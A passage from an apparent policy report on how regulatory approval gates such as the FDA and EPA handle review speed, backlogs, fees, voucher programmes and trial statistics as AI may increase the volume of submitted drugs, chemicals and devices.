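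AI-enabled devices mostly use the 510(k) route too. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues (2025) studied 950 of them in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Sixty of the devices had been recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. Recalls were more common for devices whose makers had reported no testing on patients or patient data. Reviewers might have caught these early faults by asking for such tests.

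There are reasons for caution here too. Only about 6 per cent of the devices had been recalled, and a recall can mean anything from a software update to taking a machine out of service. Many AI-enabled devices are scanners with some AI inside, so the recall may have had nothing to do with the AI. Dai and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. Large companies sell more units and may be better at finding and reporting faults.

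Clearance is much quicker than premarket approval and usually needs no clinical trial, which is surely sensible for a slightly better blood-pressure cuff. It suits diagnostic software less well, since two programs can have the same intended use and similar methods but make different mistakes because their developers trained them on data from different patients.

### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which aimed to give companies a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the legal standards for safety and effectiveness stayed the same. The agency planned to save time by staying in closer contact with the company, reading parts of the application as they arrived, and holding a meeting where reviewers and senior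 officials would discuss the drug.

To qualify, a product had to serve at least one of five national priorities:

- responding to a public health crisis
- offering an innovative, breakthrough treatment
- meeting a large unmet medical need
- bringing drug manufacturing to the United States or strengthening supply chains
- making medicines more affordable

The last two have little to do with whether a drug works. The FDA has no power to regulate prices, but the vouchers let it reward a company for lowering them.

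#### How much time the vouchers saved

The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the products by November 2026. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that several approvals came eight months or more sooner than they otherwise would have. These included Otarmeni, the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness, and Foundayo, Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill. A child born deaf may benefit a good deal from being treated eight months earlier.

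Judging by the public dates, the FDA seldom met its own target. Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), a critical comment from a consumer group, lists the first seven approvals. They came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced each voucher, with a range of 3 to 189 days. These intervals do not measure review time, because a review can begin before or after the award. The cancer drug Bizengri, approved after three days, was already on a priority timetable, so its review must have been nearly complete when the voucher arrived.

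Many of the products were also fairly easy to review. The first four approvals were for an antibiotic that has been in use for decades, a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, a new use for a lung cancer drug and a new combination of two existing cancer drugs. Only the fifth, Foundayo, had an active ingredient the FDA had never approved before. Staff chose some of the early drugs because they could vet them quickly, according to the Associated Press (2026). The results are therefore weak evidence of how fast officials could safely review an unfamiliar molecule designed by AI.

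Officials could still refuse or delay approval for a product with a voucher, despite the very short deadline. The FDA did not approve bitopertin, a treatment for a rare blood disorder, and it delayed the reviews of two products partly over safety concerns, including a patient's death.

#### What happened inside the reviews

The Lilly review shows how a short deadline can affect the evidence without a change in the law. Lilly asked the FDA to cut its usual sixty-day check for completeness to one week, and they agreed on two weeks. According to the Associated Press, data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing, and when reviewers objected, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The AP's report relies on anonymous staff, and the health department declined to discuss the details. A department spokesman said reviewers could adjust timelines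 as needed and that the programme prioritised rigorous science.

It was also unclear who decided whether to approve a drug. According to the FDA, the division that normally handles the drug makes the decision. The Associated Press reported that a committee of senior officials voted and the staff reviewers did not. It also reported that two senior officials had declined to sign approvals because they doubted the scheme was legal. Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under President George W. Bush, thought federal law gave the commissioner wide discretion over how to organise reviews. But he expected the scheme not to last, because neither Congress nor a formal regulation had established it.

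Reviewing some drugs faster can delay reviews of others. The Center for Science in the Public Interest cites a news report that the FDA's dermatology division had to work only on bitopertin and still asked for more time. The drug centre had lost about a fifth of its staff over the previous year. User fees had sped up reviews by adding reviewers, whereas the vouchers mostly moved a few applications to the front of the queue.

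#### Claims of preferential treatment

Ten of the 22 vouchers went to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. FDA staff hurried to vet vouchers for Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for the news conference where President Trump announced that both companies would cut the prices of their obesity drugs. In April 2026 he ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and it issued three within a week. The Center found no stated reason for 13 of the 22 awards.

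A company that gets a faster review by pleasing the president has a reason to keep pleasing him, and a reviewer who knows why the review was sped up may find it harder to reject the drug. The administration could answer that the bargain was public, since affordability was one of the announced priorities, and patients do gain from lower prices as well as from earlier approval. Drug companies also had complaints, and RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* describes their requests for a clearer process.

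Two former senior officials objected to the timetable. Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre in 2025, said the aim should be efficiency, not speed, as Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026) reported. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who co-wrote the 2024 cancer study, said that reviewing a drug in one to two months had no scientific precedent. Indinavir's 42-day review suggests there was one, but that was a single urgently needed drug in an epidemic, and the FDA did not promise the same speed to a list of favoured companies.

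The critics have some statistical support. In a study cited by the Center, drugs approved between 1997 and 2014 needed 38 per cent more safety changes to their labels after approval if they had used one of the FDA's faster programmes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because drugs in these programmes often treat serious diseases and reach the market after smaller trials. More unexpected safety problems would be likely even if the review had taken a year.

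#### The reported shelving

On 12 November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the scheme. The agency had awarded no vouchers since its commissioner left in May. According to McGovern, one source said FDA leaders had told companies they were not moving forward with it. Career scientists had taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still under review, and the senior committee had not vetted the two most recent approvals. The health department disputes that the scheme has been shelved, saying the pilot continues and the FDA is using comments from a public hearing in June to improve it.

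The first voucher drug was approved in December 2025, so nobody can yet tell whether the voucher drugs are less safe than others. A drug's harms can take years to become clear. Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved just before a deadline in 1999, was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Less waiting or less evidence

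A voucher saves less than a year, while accelerated approval can bring a drug to patients several years sooner because it comes before the confirmatory trial is finished. By the end of the period Liu and colleagues studied, a successful cancer drug typically took 3.6 years to move from accelerated to regular approval. Patients may have gained years of access to drugs for the 20 uses that proved beneficial. The other 26 uses were never shown to be beneficial, and many of the patients who took the drugs for them had side effects and large bills.

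Whether that is a good exchange depends on the patient. Someone with a few months to live and no other treatment could reasonably accept a less than even chance. Someone with a mild chronic condition probably shouldn't, particularly if a decent treatment already exists. Relaxing the evidence requirement in general, as the FDA is increasingly willing to do by accepting one pivotal trial, is harder to justify than relaxing it only for desperate cases with a trustworthy surrogate endpoint.

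A reform that only cuts waiting reduces *d*, the years of delay in the earlier comparison, and leaves *s*, the share of harmful products that the gate stops, roughly unchanged. Hiring reviewers comes closest to this. A hard deadline also reduces *d*, but it seems to lower *s* when officials are short of time. Postponing evidence until after approval can reduce *d* by much more, but how far *s* falls depends on how soon the missing trial results arrive and whether the authority acts on a bad result.

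Tabarrok and Amodei can fairly point to HIV drugs and user fees as proof that an approval gate can become faster and save lives. But the same history also gives Kulveit and colleagues reason to worry. Reviewers under a deadline could still legally refuse a drug, and the FDA sometimes did, but the deadline studies suggest that they approved some drugs they would have labelled differently, or not approved, with another month to think. Most of the safe gains in speed came from having more people to read applications, which becomes expensive if AI sends the authority many more of them.

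## How gates cope when submissions outgrow reviewers

No product regulator has yet faced the surge in applications that AI might cause. The closest test began in June 2016, when the US Congress sharply increased the number of decisions the EPA had to make on new chemicals but kept the ninety-day deadline. The EPA fell behind, and companies began sending it fewer notices.

### The EPA after 2016

Before 2016, EPA staff screened incoming notices, made formal findings on about a fifth of new chemicals and dropped the rest from review. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, said in *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 2026) that officials sometimes let a chemical through because they were reasonably confident it was safe, and sometimes because the ninety days ran out before they could act.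 Since 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on every notice.

That meant about five times as many findings, though probably less than five times the work, because the chemicals officials used to drop were mostly the easier ones. The EPA kept up at first. By its own statistics, companies filed 450 notices in fiscal 2017 and the agency completed 485. Completions fell to 145 by fiscal 2023 and rose to 216 in 2024, when companies filed only 192 notices.

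*Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, by the lawyers Prero, Culleen and colleagues, gives lower figures for completions than the EPA does, with 165 in fiscal 2024 and 135 in 2025. Withdrawals probably explain most of the difference. The EPA counts a notice as completed when the company withdraws it, and about a fifth of completions since 2016 have been withdrawals. Taking a fifth off the EPA's 216 leaves about 172, close to the report's 165.

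Counts of the backlog vary as well. According to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), the EPA had 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 had waited more than ninety days, including 307 that had waited more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog at 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January. The law firm's count appears to be higher because it covers every kind of new-chemical submission, including requests for low-volume exemptions.

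A review can legally take more than ninety days if the applicant agrees to pause the review period. EPA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that applicants had done so in almost all the late cases, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). Applicants also cause some of the delay. When the EPA worked through 106 low-volume requests in the spring of 2025, it had to wait for more information from the company on about one in five, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* (2025). But an applicant takes a risk if it refuses the EPA's request for more time, because officials may decide that they have too little information, and the law then lets them forbid production.

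#### Why the EPA fell behind

Filings to the EPA fell by more than half between fiscal 2017 and 2024, so a surge in submissions can't explain its queue of chemical reviews. The agency was completing fewer reviews, which it blamed on a shortage of staff and resources. According to *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025), GAO largely sided with the manufacturers and faulted the lack of a standardised process.

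Both explanations have some support. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA struggled to recruit and train the people it needed. Freedhoff told the Senate hearing that the chemicals office had about 40 fewer staff than the roughly 360 it had at the end of 2024, and that a third of the lawyers who supported its work had left. But the budget had been growing. The Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) reports that the EPA allocated an average of $59.7 million a year to its chemical review programme between fiscal 2016 and 2022, and $96.4 million in fiscal 2025. By the lawyers' count, decisions on new chemicals fell that year. The programme also reviews chemicals already on the market, so new chemicals may have received little of the extra money. Even so, a regulator evidently can't turn money into decisions quickly.

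The EPA does not seem to have coped by approving full notices with little scrutiny. Prero and colleagues found that 84 per cent of its decisions in fiscal 2025 imposed some restriction. Richard Engler, a chemist who spent 17 years at the EPA and now speaks for an industry coalition, told the Senate hearing that the agency restricts nearly all substances except those with low hazard to both health and the environment. He said it does so even when companies show that harmful exposure is extremely unlikely.

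Engler sees this as excessive caution. It could also result from overload, because applying a standard set of restrictions takes less thought than working out whether a particular chemical needs them. If so, an overloaded gate that blocks submissions by default can become worse at distinguishing between cases without becoming more lenient.

The EPA cleared its backlog of low-volume requests in 2025 by grouping similar chemicals, having specialists work on a file at the same time, and asking companies about apparent mistakes early on. These changes are sensible, but the agency didn't tell Bloomberg Law how many requests it had granted. Kyla Bennett of the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility said she would doubt the reviews if it had granted them all. Environmental groups had earlier accused the first Trump administration of rubber-stamping applications to cut a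 backlog from 500 to 200 between 2019 and 2021. Outsiders can't tell whether reviews have become more efficient or more superficial unless they can see the decisions and the reasons for them.

### Why companies file fewer notices

Higher fees, long delays and a shortage of new inventions could each explain the fall in filings.

Fees were probably not the main cause of the decline. The EPA set the fee for a notice at $16,000 in October 2018 and raised it to $37,000 in 2024. The agency accepts that higher fees tend to coincide with fewer notices. But the American Chemistry Council, which counts exemption requests as well as full notices, says the steepest drop came in fiscal 2017, before either change. It also reports a small rise in fiscal 2025, after the larger increase. Small businesses get an 80 per cent discount, and $37,000 is little for a large company compared with the cost of a production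 line.

Delay fits the timing better. GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 said they had experienced delays. One had withdrawn its bid for a large government contract because it couldn't be sure of getting permission in time to avoid penalties. Engler said many of his coalition's members had given up on the American market and were registering their chemicals in Europe, Canada or Asia. GAO's sample was too small to represent the industry, and all these companies would benefit from quicker reviews. Still, one would expect a business to behave this way if it couldn't tell whether permission would take six months or three years. The likelihood of restrictions, which also dates from 2016, may put them off too.

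If chemists had simply invented less, filings should have fallen in other countries too. Industry testimony that companies are launching abroad suggests that filings there did not fall, but comparing national registration figures would be a better test. Companies have also not just switched to the lighter route of requesting exemptions, since both kinds of filing have fallen. GAO's totals imply an average of about 310 full notices and 310 exemption requests a year between June 2016 and November 2024, compared with 192 full notices and 242 exemption requests in fiscal 2024.

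The queue therefore most likely discouraged applicants. Queues stop growing when enough companies give up, but then nobody at the EPA chooses which chemicals the public loses. A faster review could bring some of the missing notices back. The American Chemistry Council thinks the small rise in 2025 came partly from the EPA's clearance of low-volume requests. An authority planning for AI should likewise expect each improvement in speed to attract some applications that companies had held back.

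### How quickly a queue can grow

Suppose *B* notices are pending, companies file *F* a year and officials decide *D* a year. If officials take the notices in order, a new one waits about *B* / *D* years. The backlog grows by *F* − *D* notices each year, so more filings lead to longer waits.

At the fiscal 2025 rate of 135 decisions a year, the May 2026 backlog of 453 notices means a wait of about 3.4 years. Prero and colleagues report that the backlog grew by 19 in fiscal 2025, which implies about 154 new notices that year. The table shows what would happen if AI tripled the number of new notices, first with the EPA making the same number of decisions and then with it making twice as many.

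| Notices a year | Decisions a year | Wait if filed now | If filed in one year | If filed in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | 135 | 3.4 years | 3.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 462 | 135 | 3.4 years | 5.8 years | 10.6 years |
| 462 | 270 | 1.7 years | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |

Even if the EPA doubled its output, the wait would be just as long three years later. To keep the queue from growing, the agency would have to make 462 decisions a year, nearly three and a half times as many as in 2025.

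This estimate is rough. Companies withdraw some notices, which shortens the queue. If withdrawals made up a fifth of all completions, the present wait would be about 2.7 years. Officials also don't review notices strictly in order. Freedhoff said that under Biden the EPA gave priority to chemicals for making semiconductors and reviewed them in about a third of the usual time, which lengthens the wait for other chemicals. But the age of the backlog fits the estimate fairly well. In May 2026, 146 of the pending chemicals had been waiting less than a year, almost as many as companies file in a year, so the EPA had probably decided very few of the recent ones.

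#### Letting the deadline decide

A legislature could get rid of the queue by letting companies go ahead when the review deadline passes without a decision. Senator Alex Padilla, who opposes the bill discussed at the Senate hearing, says it would do this in several circumstances. If that rule applied to every notice and the EPA still made 135 decisions a year, about 12 per cent of new chemicals would enter the market unreviewed at the current rate of filing. If filings tripled, the share would be 71 per cent, close to the 80 per cent before 2016.

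Officials would presumably review the most worrying chemicals first, so the unreviewed ones would be safer than average. But they would be choosing with very little information, because the law requires no minimum set of tests. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse warned that a company expecting a bad decision could answer the EPA's questions slowly and wait for automatic approval, and Freedhoff agreed that such a rule could encourage this. Pausing the clock while the applicant prepares its answers, as the FDA already does in 510(k) reviews, would remove that incentive.

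A drug trial can already begin by default thirty days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. If applications tripled and the FDA hired nobody, reviewers would have a third as much time for each one. A shortage of reviewers is not a legal ground for a hold. Ethics boards would also have more trial plans to read.

### Whether an AI surge has arrived

Chemical filings show no sign of an AI-driven surge. They are still below their 2016 level, though long delays could be hiding some new inventions. Drug approvals haven't surged either, with the FDA approving 55 novel drugs in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. But a surge of AI-designed molecules would take years to reach approval, and would show up first in applications to begin human trials. The FDA's drug centre had received more than 500 submissions with some AI component by 2023, but that figure doesn't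 count extra drugs, because in many of the submissions the applicant had used AI to analyse data or plan a trial.

The FDA authorised six AI-enabled devices in 2015 and 223 in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. These are still a small part of the agency's work, since it clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) route. Many of the AI-enabled devices are also new versions of scanners that companies would have submitted anyway.

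Even a modest increase in submissions would reach the FDA when it is short of staff. In November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies after the previous year's layoffs and early retirements (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A lawyer Bilodeau interviewed did not expect the shortage to end soon. The agency's excellent record of meeting its drug deadlines comes from applications filed in fiscal 2024, many of which it decided before the departures, so the record is not good evidence of how the present staff would cope with more submissions.

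The surge is easiest to see where a submission takes little work to produce. arXiv, the website where scientists post papers before journals review them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Its moderators, who check that papers are suitable but don't referee them, were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. AI can write a passable paper in an afternoon, but it can't produce the results of a two-year trial that quickly, so the time needed to gather evidence protects the FDA from a surge like arXiv's. The EPA has less protection, because a company can file a premanufacture notice without doing any new tests.

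#### Limits on each applicant

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described as a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose that month, to a record 42,152. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen more without it. But such a limit affects only frequent submitters, and co-authors can get around it by taking turns to submit. It will do little if most of the growth comes from many researchers each writing one more paper.

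The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has a similar rule. In 2025 it limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year because some had submitted very large numbers, apparently with help from AI. At least one had submitted more than forty in a single round. Few researchers apply more than six times a year, so the limit mostly protects reviewers from extreme cases. That may be enough, as long as AI leads only a few people to submit in bulk.

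Neither arXiv nor NIH is an approval gate in the legal sense, since a scientist can publish elsewhere or find other money. A cap on submissions would be more serious at a gate that controls the whole market. It would usefully make companies choose which candidates to submit, since they usually know more about them than the authority does. But a company would choose the most profitable candidates, and others might benefit the public more. A large firm could also divide its applications among subsidiaries unless the rule counted them together. And if a company had seven good drugs, a limit of six would keep one from patients for no medical reason.

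### Fees that pay for reviewers

Fees have an advantage over caps because the authority's income grows with its workload. They helped the FDA review drugs much faster after 1992. A new drug application now costs the company more than $4 million.

The EPA's fees are far too small to have that effect. In an ordinary year, they cover less than a twentieth of the cost of the work they are meant to support. The agency estimated that cost in 2024 at $146.8 million a year. The Congressional Research Service found that the EPA collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million in every fiscal year from 2019 to 2024 except one, when it began charging for reviews of a batch of existing chemicals. Chris Jahn, the head of the American Chemistry Council, says in SmartBrief's *TSCA at 10*, a sponsored interview, that fees fund roughly a quarter of the programme, but that is the share the law aims for.

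If filings tripled from 154 to 462, the extra notices would bring in at most $11.4 million a year in fees. If a reviewer costs $200,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 57 people. The whole chemicals office has about 320, including those who work on existing chemicals. The additional staff would help, but they seem unlikely to triple the number of decisions. The EPA could charge much more, but that might drive away small companies and chemicals with modest sales. The Congressional Research Service also doubts that money would speed up the most complex reviews much.

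Timing is another difficulty. A wave of AI-designed chemicals could arrive within months, but new toxicologists take years to become confident reviewers, and experienced staff have to stop reviewing to train them. The authority would need to hire before the fees came in, and to know that the fees would continue. Congress gave the EPA the power to charge them only until 30 September 2026, and at the end of June neither of the committees working on a renewal had formally introduced its bill. Software that reads applications could be expanded much faster than a staff, but it would raise the question of whether the staff or the software was judging them.

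### Lighter review for familiar products

An authority can also save time by not studying the same risk twice. Once EPA scientists understand the hazards of a type of chemical, they can focus on how people will be exposed to each new version. Freedhoff and Engler both recommended this at the Senate hearing, though they disagree about much else in chemicals law. The EPA already does this for some materials used in making semiconductors, and still reviews certain types in under ninety days.

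It works because the officials' earlier reasoning is sound and applies to the new case. The Senate bill would go further and let some chemicals skip the review if they are equivalent to one already on the EPA's inventory. Most chemicals on that list have never been reviewed under the law, as Freedhoff pointed out, so being equivalent to one would often not show that a new chemical is safe. Senator Jeff Merkley gave the example of oil made from melted plastic, which companies might compare to naphtha, a petroleum product. The plastic oil can contain additives that naphtha doesn't.

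Sorting by quantity can put substances in the light tier before officials understand the risk well enough. The EPA, for example, approved more than 600 PFAS through its low-volume route before deciding that they were too complex and persistent for a thirty-day review. AI could make this mistake more common if it produces many substances unlike anything the reviewers have seen. A cautious authority would therefore give the lighter review only to products that resemble ones it has examined. That would save a lot of time if companies used AI to improve known materials, but little if they used it to find new kinds.

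A related idea is to grant narrower permission. When the EPA approves a full notice, the chemical usually joins the inventory and other companies may use it for other purposes, so reviewers have to consider many possible uses. The Senate bill would create a "stewardship" route, under which a chemical stays off the inventory and every company in the supply chain must keep to the uses in the application. Officials would have less to assess, and any new use would need a new review. Freedhoff liked the idea but thought it would be hard to run. Setting it up would take the scientists who review applications away from the queue, probably for a year or more.

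### Approving a device's changes in advance

AI-enabled devices add submissions in a different way, because the manufacturer can keep improving a product the FDA has already reviewed. Under the usual rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application. A company that made such a change every three months would file twelve applications in three years for one device.

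In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve a range of future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The applicant submits a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, the plan lists the changes the company expects to make, describes how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a plan for a program that looks for tumours on scans might let the company release a version retrained on images from additional hospitals, provided that the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms.

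The official still makes a real decision, but about the testing method rather than each result. This saves the most time when the test is good. If the fixed test images come mainly from one group of patients, the program could get worse for others and still pass every time. A company that releases many versions may also gradually fit the program to the test. The FDA can reduce both risks by requiring fresh test data and reports from actual use, but it has to anticipate the risks when it reviews the plan.

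Congress requires applicants who seek 510(k) clearance by comparing a new device with an earlier one to use the version the FDA reviewed, not one the company has since changed under a plan. This makes it harder for a series of small, unreviewed changes to become the starting point for the next device, as could otherwise happen in chains like the one behind the DePuy hip implant.

The method suits software because a company can repeat the same test on every version at little cost. It would be much harder to apply to drugs or chemicals, because moving a few atoms can turn a harmless molecule into a toxic one. No equivalent of the fixed set of images can yet reliably rule this out without new experiments.

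## Whether trial evidence still filters when candidates are cheap

Officials rely on new experiments to tell a good drug from a useless one. But patients improve or worsen for many reasons, so a group taking a useless drug will sometimes do better than a group taking a placebo by chance. The FDA's trial requirements make such flukes rare for any one drug. If AI makes candidates cheap and companies test many more weak ones, flukes could still account for a large share of approvals.

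### The arithmetic of false approvals

That share depends on three numbers. The significance level sets the first, which is the chance that a drug with no effect passes its trial. The usual level of 5 per cent covers flukes in both directions, apparent harm as well as apparent benefit, so a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. The second is power, the chance that an effective drug passes, and the examples below assume 90 per cent. The third is the share of tested drugs that work. For a single drug, statisticians call this the prior probability, the chance that it works as judged before the trial results are seen.

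Call the significance level *a*, the power *P* and the share that work *w*. Out of *N* drugs, *N* × *w* × *P* work and pass, while *N* × (1 − *w*) × *a* are useless and pass anyway. The share of approvals that are false is therefore

(1 − *w*) × *a* / [(1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *P*]

*N* cancels out, so testing more drugs raises this share only if the new candidates are worse than the old ones, which lowers *w*. In the table, AI lets companies test ten times as many drugs, but the number that work rises only from 30 to 50.

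| Drugs tested | Drugs that work | Trials required | Good drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | One | 27 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 100 | 30 | Two | 24.3 | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | One | 45 | 23.8 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 50 | Two | 40.5 | 0.6 | 1.4% |

With one trial, patients gain 18 more good drugs and 22 more useless ones, even though no company cheated or official lowered the standard. An official reading a single application might see nothing wrong with it, because a result due to chance looks like a real one. To judge the application properly, the official also needs to know how often drugs of that kind work.

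A second trial removes nearly all the false approvals, but it also excludes four or five good drugs that fail one of the two by chance. Companies could avoid most of these losses by enrolling about a quarter more patients in each trial, which would raise its power to 95 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the two trials are independent. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that two trials with the same design can share a flaw, and that two different designs may be more persuasive. If a shared flaw let 1 per cent of useless drugs through both trials, nine or ten of the 950 would be approved instead of fewer than one.

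Earlier trials also reduce the share of false approvals. Suppose the 1,000 drugs first go through phase 2 trials that stop 90 per cent of the useless ones and pass 80 per cent of the good ones. Then 135 drugs reach phase 3, and 40 of them work. That is about 30 per cent, the same share as in the smaller group in the table, so a single phase 3 trial would again leave about 6 per cent of approvals false. Cheap candidates are therefore much less worrying if companies still run proper phase 2 trials rather than skipping them to save time.

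### When testing a useless drug pays

Companies won't test weak candidates if they expect to lose money on them. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models a regulator facing a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does. Suppose the company knows that the drug is useless. Testing it still pays, on average, if

profit from approval × chance of passing by luck > cost of the trial

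The regulator can remove this temptation by setting the significance level no higher than the trial's cost divided by the profit. Tetenov estimates that ratio at around 15 per cent for an average phase 3 trial, so a 2.5 per cent level would be far stricter than needed to deter such companies.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) is less reassuring because it considers cheaper trials and much more profitable drugs. In its simplest example, a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing. A company testing a useless drug loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million if approval is worth $1 billion. In the second case, if companies test twenty useless drugs for every good one and good drugs pass 80 per cent of the time, 56 per cent of the approved drugs would be useless.

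They also compare simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that phase 3 costs $50 million in total and approval is worth $10 billion. If two trials must both succeed, a useless drug loses $44 million on average. With one trial at a 0.5 per cent significance level, it breaks even. If success in either of two trials is enough, it gains $444 million. The FDA doesn't normally follow such a loose rule, but it did approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial succeeded and another failed.

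AI could make trials cheaper by finding suitable patients and handling paperwork. This would help honest companies, but it would also make it cheaper to test drugs that probably don't work in the hope that they pass by chance. The next table shows a company's average gain or loss from testing a useless drug when approval is worth $1 billion. Under the two-trial rule, the company stops if the first trial fails.

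| Cost of each trial | One trial required | Two trials required |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | −$25 million | −$51 million |
| $25 million | $0 | −$25 million |
| $10 million | +$15 million | −$10 million |
| $1 million | +$24 million | −$0.4 million |

One objection to this kind of argument, published in The Cancer Letter, is that a company has to pay for the earlier phases too. In its example, a company starts with 400 useless drugs. Phase 2 trials at $5 million each eliminate 360 of them, and phase 3 trials of the remaining 40, at $22 million each, yield one approval by luck. The company would need well over $2.5 billion in profit from that drug to come out ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone gambles this way today. But if AI cut the cost of both phases to a fifth, the total would be less than $600 million.

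Bates and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out insurers who won't pay much for a doubtful drug, lawsuits, and damage to a company's reputation. Companies also seldom know for certain that a drug is useless, but the problem remains because a company can honestly hope that an unlikely drug will work. If a trial costs $50 million, approval brings $1 billion in profit and only one trial is required, testing is profitable for any drug with more than about a 3 per cent chance of working. Nearly half of the approved drugs near that threshold would be useless. If two trials are required, the threshold rises to almost 7 per cent, and only about one in a hundred approved drugs near it would be useless.

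### Whether AI finds better candidates

AI might instead raise the share of candidates that work. If half the drugs entering phase 3 worked, fewer than 3 per cent of those approved on a single trial would be ineffective. To keep that share below 10 per cent, at least a fifth of the drugs entering phase 3 would have to work.

| Source | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
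| *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials* | 80–90% | about 40%, similar to past averages | not given |
| PitchBook's figures, reported in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* | 80–90%, against 40–65% for the industry | 40%, against 29% for the industry | not given |
| Roland, for small companies over the latest three years | 75% | on par with similar programmes without AI | too few to analyse |

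The phase 1 results are impressive but provide little evidence about whether the drugs work. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dosage, so a higher success rate there means more molecules reach phase 2, but not necessarily that a larger share of them help patients. If phase 1 success rises from 50 to 75 per cent and phase 2 success stays at 40 per cent, 30 of every 100 drugs entering phase 1 reach phase 3 instead of 20.

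Phase 2 is more informative. The success rate of 40 per cent is higher than PitchBook's industry average but no higher than the one in the first analysis. PitchBook counted only ten completed trials at AI-focused companies, and even if all ten had been in phase 2, four successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. PitchBook nevertheless expects the overall chance of success to rise from about 8 per cent to 18 per cent if the early results persist.

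Roland fairly points out in AI's favour that if AI were merely rushing weak drugs through phase 1, they should fail more often in phase 2, and so far they don't. AI therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the quality of drug candidates, though it hasn't clearly raised it either. Success rates across the industry haven't changed.

Most of the programmes Roland examined used AI to design a molecule for a known biological target. Fewer used it to find a new target, as Insilico did for rentosertib. New targets are riskier because nobody has shown that acting on them helps patients. *w* could therefore rise if companies use AI mainly to improve molecules for proven targets, or fall if they pursue many new ones.

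No AI-designed drug had received full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). It will take several years of phase 3 results to settle whether trials still filter out drugs that don't work when candidates are cheap to produce.

### One pivotal trial as the default

While this evidence was still coming in, the FDA moved to ask for fewer trials. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one good trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Martin Makary was then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad headed its centre for vaccines and other biological products. Confirmatory evidence can include laboratory work on how the drug acts, results for a related disease, or data on similar drugs.

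They accept that a second trial cuts a useless drug's chance of success from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that this protection matters most when companies test inert substances with little idea of what they do. Researchers now usually know how a drug is meant to act, they say, and can check whether it changes the body as expected. They also point out that two trials can both mislead if they use a poor comparison treatment or a dubious measure of success, and that reviewers could examine one trial more carefully. They say a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and hope that dropping the second one will bring drugs to patients sooner and weaken companies' case for high prices.

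The policy change is smaller than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals since 2017 had most often rested on one study. In cancer, most approvals already rested on single trials. Analysts at RBC called the policy "more evolution than revolution", according to BioSpace's *It's Official*.

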